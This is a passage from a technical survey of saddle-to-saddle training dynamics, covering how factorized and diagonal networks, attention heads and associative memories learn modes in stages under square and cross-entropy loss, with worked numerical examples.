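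For later phases, the theorem holds only under a condition. If the flow arrives near a saddle, and a non-negligible part of its tiny deviation from the saddle lies along the top eigenvector of −∇f(W) there, then it leaves the saddle as the algorithm does. Li and colleagues expect this condition to hold in all but exceptional cases but did not prove it. They proved that when f is convex and U is square, every resting point of the flow is either a global minimum or a saddle with downward curvature. A randomly started flow has probability zero of converging to such a saddle, and so of staying on a plateau forever. In their simulations, gradient descent recovered a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from 30 percent of its entries, and its path approached the algorithm's as the starting matrix was made closer to zero.

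Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, when many matrices fit the data, gradient flow from a very small start finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues used the greedy algorithm to refute this with a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix whose known entries are 1 in position (1, 3) and 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3). The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400. The algorithm stops at the rank-1 matrix wwᵀ with w = (1, 100, 1, 100), which matches all the known entries but has a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishing start ends at the same matrix, so it favours low rank over a small nuclear norm.

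Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, described similar dynamics for linear networks with any number of layers. They let the variance of the initial weights shrink as a power of the network's width. A very wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if the variance shrinks more slowly than 1/width, and close to a saddle and far from any global minimum if it shrinks faster. For the limit of extremely small variance, they proved a theorem about the path between the first two saddles. They conjectured that gradient descent then passes a sequence of saddles of increasing rank, and supported this with numerical experiments.

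### Diagonal factors and the time until active

The steps after the first are hard to prove because the tiny size of each unlearned direction at the start of a plateau depends on all earlier stages. These sizes are easy to track when the factors are diagonal. If A and B are diagonal with entries u_i and v_i, their product is diagonal with entries u_i v_i. Its singular values are the absolute values of these entries, and its rank is the number of nonzero entries. The singular directions are the coordinate axes throughout training, so it only remains to determine when each coordinate grows.

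Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied networks of the form h(x; u ⊙ v), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and h is any function with continuous second derivatives. Let g_i be the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product u_i v_i. Gradient flow gives du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i, so the sum w_i = u_i + v_i follows

dw_i/dt = g_i w_i.

On a plateau the network barely changes, so each g_i is nearly constant and w_i grows or shrinks exponentially. If we write w_i as α to the power b_i and measure time in units of log(1/α), then b_i starts at 1 and falls at the rate g_i.

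A coordinate becomes active with a positive product when b_i reaches 0, because w_i is then of order one. It becomes active with a negative product when b_i reaches 2. At that point w_i has shrunk to order α². The difference u_i² − v_i² equals (u_i + v_i)(u_i − v_i) and keeps its initial value of order α², so u_i − v_i must have grown to order one. The time until coordinate i becomes active is therefore

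Δ_i = (b_i − 1 + sign(g_i)) / g_i.

Δ_i is b_i/g_i for positive g_i and (2 − b_i)/|g_i| for negative g_i. If g_i is zero, the coordinate never becomes active at this saddle, so Δ_i is infinite.

These times define an algorithm. The coordinate with the smallest Δ_i becomes active next, and each b_i decreases by g_i times that waiting time. The active coordinates then train to a new resting point, and the time this takes does not increase as α shrinks. The g_i take new values there, and the next stage begins.

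For example, take a linear regression with three inputs, each with mean square 1. The first two have correlation 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Suppose the average products of the target with the inputs are 1, 0.9 and 0.4. With square loss, the algorithm runs as follows, with all times in units of log(1/α):

| Active coordinates | g₁, g₂, g₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃ at the start of the stage | Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ | Next to become active |
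|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.9, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.11, 2.5 | Coordinate 1 at time 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.6 | ∞, 1, 1.5 | Coordinate 2 at time 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.2 | ∞, ∞, 0.5 | Coordinate 3 at time 2.5 |

After the first step, coordinate 2 becomes active before coordinate 3, even though the loss is steepest along coordinate 3, where the slope is 0.4 compared with 0.1 for coordinate 2. This happens because coordinate 2 was already close to becoming active when coordinate 1 fit most of what coordinate 2 would have fit. Activating coordinate 2 lowers the loss by 0.014, while activating coordinate 3 later lowers it by 0.08. An algorithm that ignored the earlier trajectory at each saddle would get the order wrong.

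### A complete proof for regression

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this kind of bookkeeping gives the entire path for linear regression with square loss. In the limit of small α, with log(1/α) as the unit of time, the vector u ⊙ v jumps from one saddle to the next, resting at each. Each saddle is the best fit among vectors that are zero outside its active coordinates. The path ends at the exact fit whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the inputs, which random data from a continuous distribution satisfy with probability one. It gives no bound on how small α must be. In the paper's experiments, agreement with the theorem deteriorated quickly after each saddle.

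The number of active coordinates does not have to rise at every step. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the input matrix Q has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and the flow goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and then to the solution (−0.2, 2). The first coordinate becomes active with the wrong sign because its input is correlated with the second one. When the second coordinate becomes active, the first returns to zero. Its b must then go from 0 to 2 before the coordinate can become negative. The jumps come at times 5, 6.7 and 23.3 in units of log(1/α), so most of the training time passes while the first coordinate is back at zero.

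Pesme and Flammarion point out that their path contradicts the common belief that the direction of most negative curvature leads to the next saddle. Greedy low-rank learning follows that direction. The two results are compatible because the theorem on later phases requires that the deviation from the saddle keep a non-vanishing share in the steepest direction. This condition fails in the regression with three inputs, where the deviation from the rank-1 saddle lies almost entirely along coordinate 2 and its share along coordinate 3, the steepest direction, vanishes as α shrinks. With full matrices and a random start, the leftover components usually overlap with the new steepest direction because no fixed axes keep them apart. The greedy rule is therefore plausible in that setting, but for general losses it remains unproved beyond the first phase.

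### The theorem for nonlinear networks

The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues extends the diagonal case to nonlinear networks and other smooth losses, for bounded data. Let T_k be the time at which the algorithm activates its k-th coordinate, in units of log(1/α), and let θ_k be the resting point that follows. For any time t strictly between T_k and T_{k+1}, the weights at time t·log(1/α) tend to θ_k as α goes to zero. At most one new coordinate becomes nonzero between consecutive resting points. The loss therefore stays on plateaus whose length is proportional to log(1/α), and the drops between them become negligibly short by comparison.

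The price of this generality is a set of three assumptions about the path itself:

- **No ties.** At each stage, a single coordinate has the smallest time until active. This assumption also includes two technical conditions: u_i and v_i start with different absolute values, and a coordinate that drops out has a nonzero g_i afterwards.
- **Strict minima.** Each resting point is a strict minimum with respect to the active coordinates, so a small disturbance of those coordinates dies out.
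- **Robust transitions.** If the fast transition starts from slightly different weights, it still leads to the same next resting point.

One cannot tell from the data in advance whether these properties hold. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked them in simulations of a single diagonal attention head that learned to imitate another. The weights returned after a disturbance on a plateau, and a disturbance at the start of a transition did not change its course. Steps were already visible at α = 0.01. The second assumption can fail under cross-entropy, where weights may grow without limit.

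The theorem applies to a transformer if the query, key, value and output matrices are all diagonal and only the attention layers train. The vector u then contains the key and value entries of all heads, and v contains the matching query and output entries. In each stage, at most one head across all layers gains rank, by at most one, in either its key-query or its output-value product. Diagonal matrices fix each head's directions before training starts, so the theorem does not cover how heads learn them.

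### Directions settle before sizes

How the directions form is known for full matrices under square loss with whitened inputs. In their work on silent alignment, Martin and colleagues derived the form of W while it is still tiny. Expressed in the singular vectors of C, its entry in row i and column j is approximately

2α² sinh(σ_i t) P_ij cosh(σ_j t),

where P is the projection onto the random subspace in which B starts. The initialization scale appears only as the factor α² in front. It controls the size of W but has no effect on its singular vectors, which turn toward those of C at a speed that does not depend on α.

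The turning is exponentially fast if the singular values are distinct. Martin and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small α, the squared distance between the space of the top k singular vectors of W and that of C shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2(σ_k − σ_{k+1})t). With singular values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and α = 0.001, this factor is 0.004 for the top direction when the first mode activates at t = 13.8, and 0.01 for the top two directions when the second mode activates at t = 23. A smaller α delays both activations without changing the rate of alignment, so the directions settle longer before the loss falls. The weights therefore turn while the loss is still flat at the start of training, and the singular values then grow one by one in order of size.

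Both phases are less sharp in high dimension. Martin and colleagues let the input, output and inner dimensions grow in proportion, so that C has many singular values, which may fill an interval without gaps. The directions on either side of any cutoff are then hard to tell apart, and the bound on the alignment error falls only as 1/t. The steps of the staircase merge into a moving front, and the remaining loss comes entirely from the modes that the front has not yet reached. If the inner dimension is too small for all the modes, the front stops once it has used up the available rank.

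These results take the dimension to infinity first and then α to zero, and the limit is clearly visible only when the initialization is very small. To compare the moving front with the theory, Martin and colleagues simulated networks with 500 input dimensions and α = 10⁻²⁰.

### Steps from the data and steps from the start

In a factorized memory, the staircase exists because the singular values of C differ. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed that other networks produce a similar loss curve for a different reason. They described a layer as a sum of units, such as hidden neurons or attention heads, and proved two general facts. First, any resting point of a narrow network is also a resting point of a wider one, for instance when one unit is copied and its output weights are divided between the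 two copies. Second, gradient flow preserves certain relations between units. Identical units stay identical, and in a linear network, units with linearly dependent weights stay dependent. A narrower network can compute the same function as a network with such relations.

A step in the loss can then mean that the network has moved from a saddle with k effective units to one with k + 1. These facts hold for any data, but they do not show that training takes this route. To argue that it does, Zhang and colleagues analyzed the growth from near zero in two-layer networks and relied on heuristic arguments for the later saddles.

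In the linear case, all units grow along the same directions, but at a different rate along each. If C has top singular values 0.5 and 0.3 and the weights start at a typical size of 0.001, then by the theorem the weights along the other directions are about 0.001^0.4, or 0.06, when those along the top direction reach order one. By then every unit has turned toward the top direction, so the weights have nearly rank one. The rank grows in steps because of the gaps between the singular values, which come from the data.

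The units themselves compete when their output is quadratic in their inner weights. An example is a head of linear attention, which omits the softmax and multiplies its key, query and value weights. The simplest model of its growth is dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches size 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.038. In the linear case, dv/dt = v, growth is exponential, and the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. The initialization therefore causes the steps, because small random differences in starting size make the heads grow at very different times.

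The two mechanisms imply different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three singular values. Adding hidden units hardly changed the loss curve of the linear network. Adding heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, because the largest initial values lie closer together when there are more heads. Making the singular values equal left the linear network with only its first plateau, while linear attention kept several. A staircase in the loss is therefore weak evidence for growth by singular directions unless the experiment also varies the data or the width.

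Low-rank weights do not always lead to a second saddle. A tanh network is almost linear near zero, so its weights at first become nearly rank one, as in a linear network. Once the weights are larger, the nonlinearity no longer preserves this structure, and they need not approach a saddle with one effective unit.

### Equal singular values

Ties between singular values are the simplest case in which modes are not learned one at a time, and the assumptions of the main theorems exclude them. Suppose two aligned modes have the same singular value of 0.5 and start with strengths 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. By the logistic solution, they reach half their final strength at t = 13.1 and t = 15.4. If both start a million times smaller, the times are 26.9 and 29.2. The delay between them is 2.3 in either case, while each mode takes 4.4 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Shrinking both starting strengths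 by the same factor delays both modes equally, so they still rise together and the rank increases by two in one step.

If all the singular values are equal, the product goes from rank zero to full rank in a single transition after the initial plateau. This case is common in artificial tasks. When every token is equally frequent and has its own answer, one-hot inputs give an association matrix whose nonzero singular values are all equal. Under square loss, a factorized memory then learns all the associations in a single drop of the loss, so the absence of a staircase is not evidence against the theory.

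### Three or more factors

With more than two factors, both the length of the plateaus and the role of ties change. Suppose L factors each contribute the same number a to a mode with singular value σ. The mode has strength a^L, and while it is small, each factor follows

da/dt = σ a^(L−1).

For L = 2 the growth is exponential, and a needs the time log(1/α)/σ to get from α to 1. For L of 3 or more, the time is (α^−(L−2) − 1)/((L − 2)σ), which is a power of 1/α. The following values are for a mode with σ = 0.5. The last column gives the strength of a second mode, with σ = 0.3, at the moment when a reaches 1 in the first, for α = 0.01:

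| Number of factors | Time for α = 0.01 | Time for α = 0.001 | Strength of the second mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 198 | 1,998 | 0.000015 |
| 4 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.00000006 |

Extra factors thus make the steps cleaner but the plateaus far longer. Li and colleagues similarly proved, for symmetric products of three or more factors that each start as a multiple of the identity matrix, that all other modes stay within a constant multiple of their starting size during the first phase, while the first mode grows to order one.

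In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) derived the same change from a logarithm to a power for ReLU networks. They also proved that the fastest direction out of the saddle at zero is approximately low-rank in the deeper layers. The ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ's weight matrix is of order ℓ^(−1/4), while the first few layers can have higher rank. Gradient flow approaches an escape direction, but not necessarily the fastest one. They conjectured that the network then visits further saddles of increasing complexity.

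Power-law growth also lets random differences in starting size separate equally strong modes in time. With three factors and σ = 0.5, a mode that starts at 0.010 takes 198 units of time, and one that starts at 0.008 takes 248. With two factors, the same difference in starting size causes a delay of only 0.45. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) proved a theorem describing the whole path for a model of this type in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*. Their model fits a tensor, an array with three or more indices, by a sum of products of vectors, and the target is a sum of components in perpendicular directions.

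Each pairing of a model component with a target component has its own activation time, which depends on the random initialization and on the strength of the target component. The pair with the earliest time activates first. After that, the next pair to activate is always the earliest one whose members are both still unused. Even if all target components are equally strong, the loss falls in steps, and the initialization determines their order. Modular addition is a target of this kind when the model has complex weights. If the model has too few components to learn the whole target, it does not necessarily learn the strongest parts.

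An attention head contains four trained matrices, but because of the softmax it does not behave like a product of four factors. When all attention scores are zero, the softmax weights every position equally, and the head outputs the average of its values. If this average is informative about the answer, the output-value product receives a gradient from the start. The gradient of the key-query product is zero until the output-value product has grown. For a diagonal head, the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore implies that the output-value product gains its first rank before the key-query product does, after a time proportional to log(1/α). Linear attention has no such default average, so its key, query and value weights have to grow together, which takes a time proportional to 1/α. If the average is uninformative, no coordinate of the softmax head becomes active on the time scale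 of log(1/α) either.

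## What changes under cross-entropy loss

Language models train on cross-entropy, but most of the theory of rank growth assumes square loss. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained their models on cross-entropy but based their theory of learning order on square loss, which approximates cross-entropy when the weights are near zero. They called the dynamics of cross-entropy a significant gap in understanding, even for a product of two matrices.

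Two features of cross-entropy cause the difficulty. The loss turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which couples the modes. Also, when the data make an answer certain, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it.

### Softmax couples the modes

Let R again be the direction in which a directly trained W would move. For cross-entropy, it is

R = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y (p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)) u_y e_xᵀ,

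where p(y|x) is the share of answer y among the examples with token x, and p̂(y|x) is the probability that the memory gives to this answer. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, so changing one score changes the probability of every answer to that token.

Suppose three tokens each have their own answer and all vectors are orthonormal. Let W store only the first association, with strength 1. The first token then has scores 1, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. R therefore contains negative terms that pair the first token with the two wrong answers. These pairs are not part of any mode of the association matrix C, so the singular vectors of W start to turn. Under square loss, a wrong answer with score zero produces no error, so singular vectors that start aligned with the modes of C stay aligned.

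The problem disappears when there are only two possible answers, because the coefficients p − p̂ for each token add up to zero and every term of R therefore has the output direction u₁ − u₂. Rank one is then enough, however many tokens the memory stores.

### One association in two factors

The simplest case is a single token with two possible answers, of which one is always right. When W is trained directly, the margin m follows dm/dt = c/(1 + exp m). If the margin is instead a product m = ab of two trained numbers, it grows at the speed c(a² + b²)/(1 + exp m). With a balanced start, a² and b² both equal m, which gives

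dm/dt = 2cm/(1 + exp m).

For scalar factors, c is the token's frequency p. In a matrix memory, c is p‖e_x‖‖u₁ − u₂‖ for factorized training and p‖e_x‖²‖u₁ − u₂‖² for direct training. The comparison below uses the same c for both, which is exact when ‖e_x‖‖u₁ − u₂‖ = 1.

While m is small, 1 + exp m is close to 2 and the margin grows like exp(ct). For a small starting margin m₀, separating the variables and integrating gives

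ct = log(m/m₀) + ½(m + m²/4 + m³/18 + …),

where the n-th term of the series is mⁿ/(n·n!). From m₀ = 10⁻⁶, the margin reaches 1 after about 14.5/c. Direct training from zero takes about 2.7/c. With c = 1, the two models reach other margins at these times:

| Margin | Loss | Time, product ab | Time, m trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 9.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
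| 3 | 0.049 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 34.4 | 152 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 235 | 2,988 |

The first plateau therefore also occurs under cross-entropy loss. The loss starts at 0.693 and has hardly changed by t = 9, because the factors still have to leave the saddle at zero. The margin then keeps growing roughly logarithmically, satisfying m ≈ log(2ct) + log m at late times, whereas under square loss the strength of a mode converges exponentially fast to a final value. The product's margin overtakes the directly trained margin at about m = 2.8, because the factor 2m in its equation, which slowed its growth near zero, now speeds it up.

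Logarithmic growth is also typical of related models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* that, for a directly trained memory with many answers, the loss of each association eventually falls in proportion to 1/(pt), which corresponds to a margin growing like log(pt). In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a simplified attention head, in which a trained value matrix is multiplied by the softmax of a trained vector. Under logistic loss, the two-answer form of cross-entropy, the remaining error summed over time grows like log t. The loss goes to zero, the softmax weights concentrate on one position, and the value matrix becomes approximately rank one while its entries keep growing.

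### The first direction

With more than two answers, the start of training still has a simple description. At W = 0, all N answers have probability 1/N, and R becomes

R₀ = the average over the data of (u_y − ū)e_xᵀ,

where ū is the plain average of all N output vectors. This is the association matrix with the average output vector removed from every target. The subtraction appears because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so raising all of them together gains nothing.

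While the factors are tiny, R stays close to R₀, which plays the role that C plays under square loss. The memory therefore learns the top mode of R₀ first, after a time of about log(1/α)/σ, where σ is that mode's singular value.

Removing the average can change both the number of modes and their content. For three tokens with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and distinct answers, C has one mode for each association, but R₀ has only two modes, with singular values 0.436 and 0.252. The top mode raises the first answer for the first token, and for the other two tokens it lowers the first answer and raises the second and third. A memory that has learned only this mode answers the first two tokens correctly and gives the third token the second token's answer. With α = 0.001, this mode activates at t = 15.8, compared with t = 13.8 for the first mode under square loss.

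Bietti and colleagues showed another effect of the subtraction, in a directly trained memory. Each input was the sum of a token's embedding and a vector for a random position in the text, and the memory had to return the token. If the answers are equally frequent, R₀ pairs each output vector with the mean input for that answer minus the mean of all inputs. The position vectors largely cancel in this difference, so one idealized gradient step from zero gives an almost perfect memory that ignores position.

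After the first mode has grown, the probabilities have changed for every token, so R₀ does not determine the later directions and R has to be computed again.

### Certain answers leave no finite saddle

In the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the flow then comes to rest at a low-rank fit. Rescaling the factors shows why this can fail under cross-entropy loss. Multiplying both factors by 1 + ε multiplies their product by 1 + 2ε, to first order. If every token has one certain answer, the loss falls by 2ε times a margin averaged over the tokens. A token's margin is the score of its correct answer minus the mean score of all answers, weighted by the memory's probabilities. The flow can rest only where the average margin is zero.

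Suppose that W scores every correct answer at least as high as any wrong one, and that at least one wrong answer scores lower. Then no term of the average is negative and at least one is positive, so scaling up the factors lowers the loss and they cannot be at a stationary point. Apart from points like W = 0, where all the scores of each token are equal, a finite stationary point can exist only if some wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Gradient descent also cannot reach the complete solution at any finite W, since the loss approaches zero only if every margin goes to infinity.

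This breaks the diagonal-weights theorem's assumption that each stage ends at a strict minimum in the active coordinates. With a single active coordinate, the loss log(1 + exp(−uv)) has no minimum. Cross-entropy meets the theorem's smoothness conditions, so the only problem is where the path ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not apply to losses with such exponential tails, although regularization might repair it. Regularization does repair it for a single association. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) changes the equation to dm/dt = 2m(c/(1 + exp m) − λ), so the margin stops at log(c/λ − 1) if λ is below c/2. If λ is larger, the association is never learned.

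### A start that softmax preserves

Because there is no finite saddle, understanding the later stages requires analyzing the whole training path. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) found a special initialization for which the singular vectors of the product stay fixed during training, as in the aligned solution for square loss. In its simplest form, their model is a factorized memory with one-hot input and output vectors and K equally frequent tokens, each with its own answer. K must be a power of two.

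The start uses the rows of a Hadamard matrix, all of whose entries are 1 or −1. For K = 4, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). They are perpendicular, and after division by √K they serve as the left and right singular vectors of W. Any matrix built from them in this way has the pattern

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | w | x | y | z |
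| Answer 2 | x | w | z | y |
| Answer 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Answer 4 | z | y | x | w |

Every column of scores contains the same four numbers in a different order, so softmax gives every column the same four probabilities, reordered in the same way. The matrix of probabilities therefore has the same pattern as the matrix of scores. The matrix of correct answers, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, also has this pattern, so R does too. All matrices with this pattern share the four Hadamard rows as eigenvectors, so the flow changes the strengths of the modes but not their directions.

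For larger powers of two, the proof relies on the fact that multiplying two Hadamard rows entry by entry gives another Hadamard row. Other orthogonal bases generally lack this property, and without it softmax rotates the singular vectors.

The mode for the all-ones row adds the same number to every score, so it has no effect on the loss and never changes. For K = 4, that leaves three modes with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃. In suitable units, the margins of the right answer over the three wrong ones are 2a₁ + 2a₂, 2a₁ + 2a₃ and 2a₂ + 2a₃, for every token. Let q₁₂, q₁₃ and q₂₃ be the probabilities that the memory still gives to these wrong answers. With a balanced start, the equations are

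da₁/dt = 2a₁(q₁₂ + q₁₃),
da₂/dt = 2a₂(q₁₂ + q₂₃),
da₃/dt = 2a₃(q₁₃ + q₂₃).

Each mode grows at a rate proportional to its own strength and to the probability of the wrong answers it helps to rule out. Each probability q depends on all three strengths, which couples the modes. In direct training, the equations lack the factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the right-hand side, so all the modes start to grow at once.

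While a₂ and a₃ are close to zero, the first mode separates the answers into two pairs but does not distinguish the answers within each pair. The equation for a₁ becomes da₁/dt = 2a₁/(1 + exp(2a₁)), which is the equation for a single association with m = 2a₁ and c = 1. The first plateau and the logarithmic growth after it therefore carry over exactly from the single-association case.

The equations give no order of learning based on the data. All associations are equally frequent, so near zero every mode grows at the same rate, and the one with the largest starting strength comes first. The theorem of Garrod and colleagues concerns the end of training instead. If all K − 1 strengths start above zero, their ratios tend to 1, so the product eventually uses every available direction equally. The proof follows the average logarithm of each mode's share of the total strength. This average never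 falls, because its rate of change is a positive multiple of

−Σ (x_i − x_j)(exp(−x_i) − exp(−x_j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of margins. A larger margin has a smaller exponential, so no pair contributes a negative amount. The average can stop rising only when all the margins are equal, which requires equal strengths.

### Flat plateaus and slow ones

In a numerical example of a later plateau, 2a₁ starts at 10⁻⁶ and the other two strengths start at 10⁻³⁰. The first mode rises at about t = 14, and the loss falls from log 4 = 1.386 toward log 2 = 0.693, the level at which the memory has narrowed each token down to two equally likely answers. At t = 20, 40 and 60, the loss is 0.731, 0.698 and 0.695, while the margin 2a₁ grows from 3.2 to 5.3 and then 6.1.

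On a plot of the loss, this would look like any other plateau, but the weights keep moving and never reach the saddle because it is at infinity. Under cross-entropy loss, the distance to a plateau shrinks roughly like 1/t, rather than exponentially as it does under square loss.

For K = 4, the slow drift does not change when the next step occurs. While a₂ and a₃ are tiny, the sums of probabilities in their equations stay at 1/2 whatever the value of a₁, so both modes keep growing like exp(t) and become active at about t = 69. The loss still falls in steps, but it also decreases slightly on the plateaus between them.

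The last modes can grow far more slowly. With a₁ and a₂ alone, all three margins are positive, so the loss can approach zero at rank two. Every q is then small, and little error remains to drive the third mode. If a₃ has reached 0.1 when the other two strengths are at 1, it takes roughly a million units of time to reach half their strength. If it has reached only 0.01, it takes more than 10⁶⁰ units. By the theorem, the three strengths still grow until their ratios approach one, but a training run of any realistic length could end at a stable rank close to two.

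With more answers, the mode strengths can move away from equality before converging to it. Garrod and colleagues simulated an example with K = 8, starting with four modes at strength 1 and three at 0.001. The four strong modes moved towards the proportions 1 : 1 : 1 : 2, because the fourth is the only one of them that excludes a particular wrong answer. Doubling this mode raises the smallest margin from 0.5 to 0.8 per unit of total strength. The squared distance from equal proportions therefore grew for most of the simulation, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually vanishes. For K = 2 and K = 4, this distance can only fall.

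Such detours may be rare from ordinary starting points. Garrod and colleagues proved that when the factors start small and random, their product already has approximately the form of R₀ halfway to activation, while the scores are still tiny. The approximation improves as the inner dimension grows. When all answers are equally frequent, the K − 1 singular values of R₀ are equal, so a memory with a large inner dimension tends to learn all its modes together.

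They also simulated training with four answers, comparing random starts with entries of about 10⁻³ to matching Hadamard starts. Both kinds of run stayed near the saddle at zero for about 1,000 steps, and then their losses fell sharply at the same time. During those steps, the singular vectors rotated in the random runs but stayed fixed in the Hadamard runs. The Hadamard equations described the random runs less accurately as the number of answers grew to K = 16.

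The result is exact but covers only a narrow case. A real vocabulary has unequal frequencies and shared answers, and its size far exceeds the inner dimension of an attention head, which could not hold K − 1 modes. Still, the result shows that a factorized memory can learn in stages under cross-entropy without any finite saddle after the first.

### Uncertain answers bring the saddles back

All of this assumes that each token determines its answer. In text, the same token has many possible successors. Suppose that a token has two answers and the more common one is right in a fraction q of cases. The equation for the product becomes

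dm/dt = 2cm(q − 1/(1 + exp(−m))),

and the margin stops at log(q/(1 − q)), where the memory's probabilities match the data. Near this point the remaining distance shrinks exponentially, as under square loss:

| Share q of the common answer | Final margin | Time for the distance to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.5/c |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 11/c |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 72/c |
| 1 | infinite | no fixed value |

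If an answer is even slightly uncertain, gradient flow converges to a finite point, but it does so more slowly the closer the answer is to certain. Uncertainty also delays the start of learning. Near zero, the margin grows like exp((2q − 1)ct), so an association with q = 0.75 takes twice as long to leave the first plateau as a certain one of the same frequency.

Li, Wang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for many answers. In their model, a random answer replaces the right one with some probability, so the loss reaches its minimum, which equals the entropy of the answers, at finite margins. If one example in ten receives a random answer from a vocabulary of 50,000, the final margin is about 13. Many settings of the weights reach this minimum, because adding the same number to all the scores of a token leaves the loss unchanged. A proof that assumes strict minima has to exclude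 this direction in weight space.

Uncertainty in language data only partly removes the problem. Several words may follow a given context in the training text, but most of the vocabulary never does, and lowering the scores of these unseen words further always reduces the loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe how the matrix of scores splits into a finite part, which matches the frequencies of the words that do occur, and an unbounded part, which separates them from the words that never occur. Earlier work derived this split for models with vanishing regularization. The unbounded part eventually dominates, and its form depends only on which words follow which contexts, not on how often.

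## Which associations are learned first

A factorized memory learns a mode with singular value σ after time of about log(1/α)/σ. When the embeddings are orthogonal and each input has its own answer, each mode is one association, and the memory learns the most frequent association first. When inputs share answers, or one input has several answers, a mode combines many associations and frequency alone does not determine the order.

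### Inputs with the same answer

Suppose there are N equally frequent one-hot inputs, and k of them have the same answer, with output vector u. Their part of the association matrix is

(1/N) u (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)ᵀ.

When k inputs share an answer, their associations form a single mode with singular value √k/N, because the sum of k perpendicular unit vectors has length √k. An input whose answer is unique forms a mode with singular value 1/N. The mode for eight inputs that share an answer therefore activates √8, or about 2.8, times sooner than the mode for an input with a unique answer.

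For example, let the inputs be eight French cities, three Italian cities and Cairo, and let the answers be their countries. Under square loss with α = 0.001, the memory learns them in three steps:

| Mode | Singular value | Activation time | Loss afterwards | Cities with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | 0.236 | 29.3 | 0.167 | 8 |
| Italian cities | 0.144 | 47.9 | 0.042 | 11 |
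| Cairo | 0.083 | 82.9 | 0 | 12 |

At rank 1, all eight French cities score 1 on France. The other four cities score almost zero on every country, so their answers depend on tiny values left over from the random initialization and are correct only by chance. At rank 2, only Cairo still scores almost zero on every country.

A directly trained matrix does not learn the shared answer any faster than the others. With one-hot inputs, each city has its own column of W, which approaches the right output vector as 1 − exp(−t/12), so all twelve associations reach half strength together at t = 8.3. Shared answers are therefore a better test for factorization than frequency, which affects the order of learning in both models. The test requires nearly perpendicular embeddings, because if the French cities have similar embeddings, an update for one also helps the others in a directly trained matrix.

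When inputs that share an answer have unequal frequencies, the singular value for that answer is the square root of the sum of their squared frequencies. Seeing one association eight times as often makes it activate eight times sooner, while adding seven equally frequent inputs with the same answer makes it activate only 2.8 times sooner. In the example, the French cities make up 67 percent of the data, but their mode activates no sooner than a single association with a frequency of 24 percent would.

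Cross-entropy changes the intermediate memory's outputs. If France, Italy and Egypt are the only possible answers, removing the average output vector leaves two modes, with singular values 0.206 and 0.115. The output direction of the top mode is 0.81 for France, −0.50 for Italy and −0.31 for Egypt. In the mode's input direction, French cities have positive entries and the other cities have negative entries, which reverse the signs of the scores. A memory with only this mode therefore outputs France for the French cities and Italy for all the others. This rank-1 memory is correct for eleven cities, and only Cairo requires the second mode.

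### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The same effect produces hierarchies when each input has several properties. One example has four equally frequent items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The association matrix has singular values 0.66, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.25. The first mode contains what the items have in common, and the second separates animals from plants. The last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Under square loss, the memory gives the canary these scores:

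| Property | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

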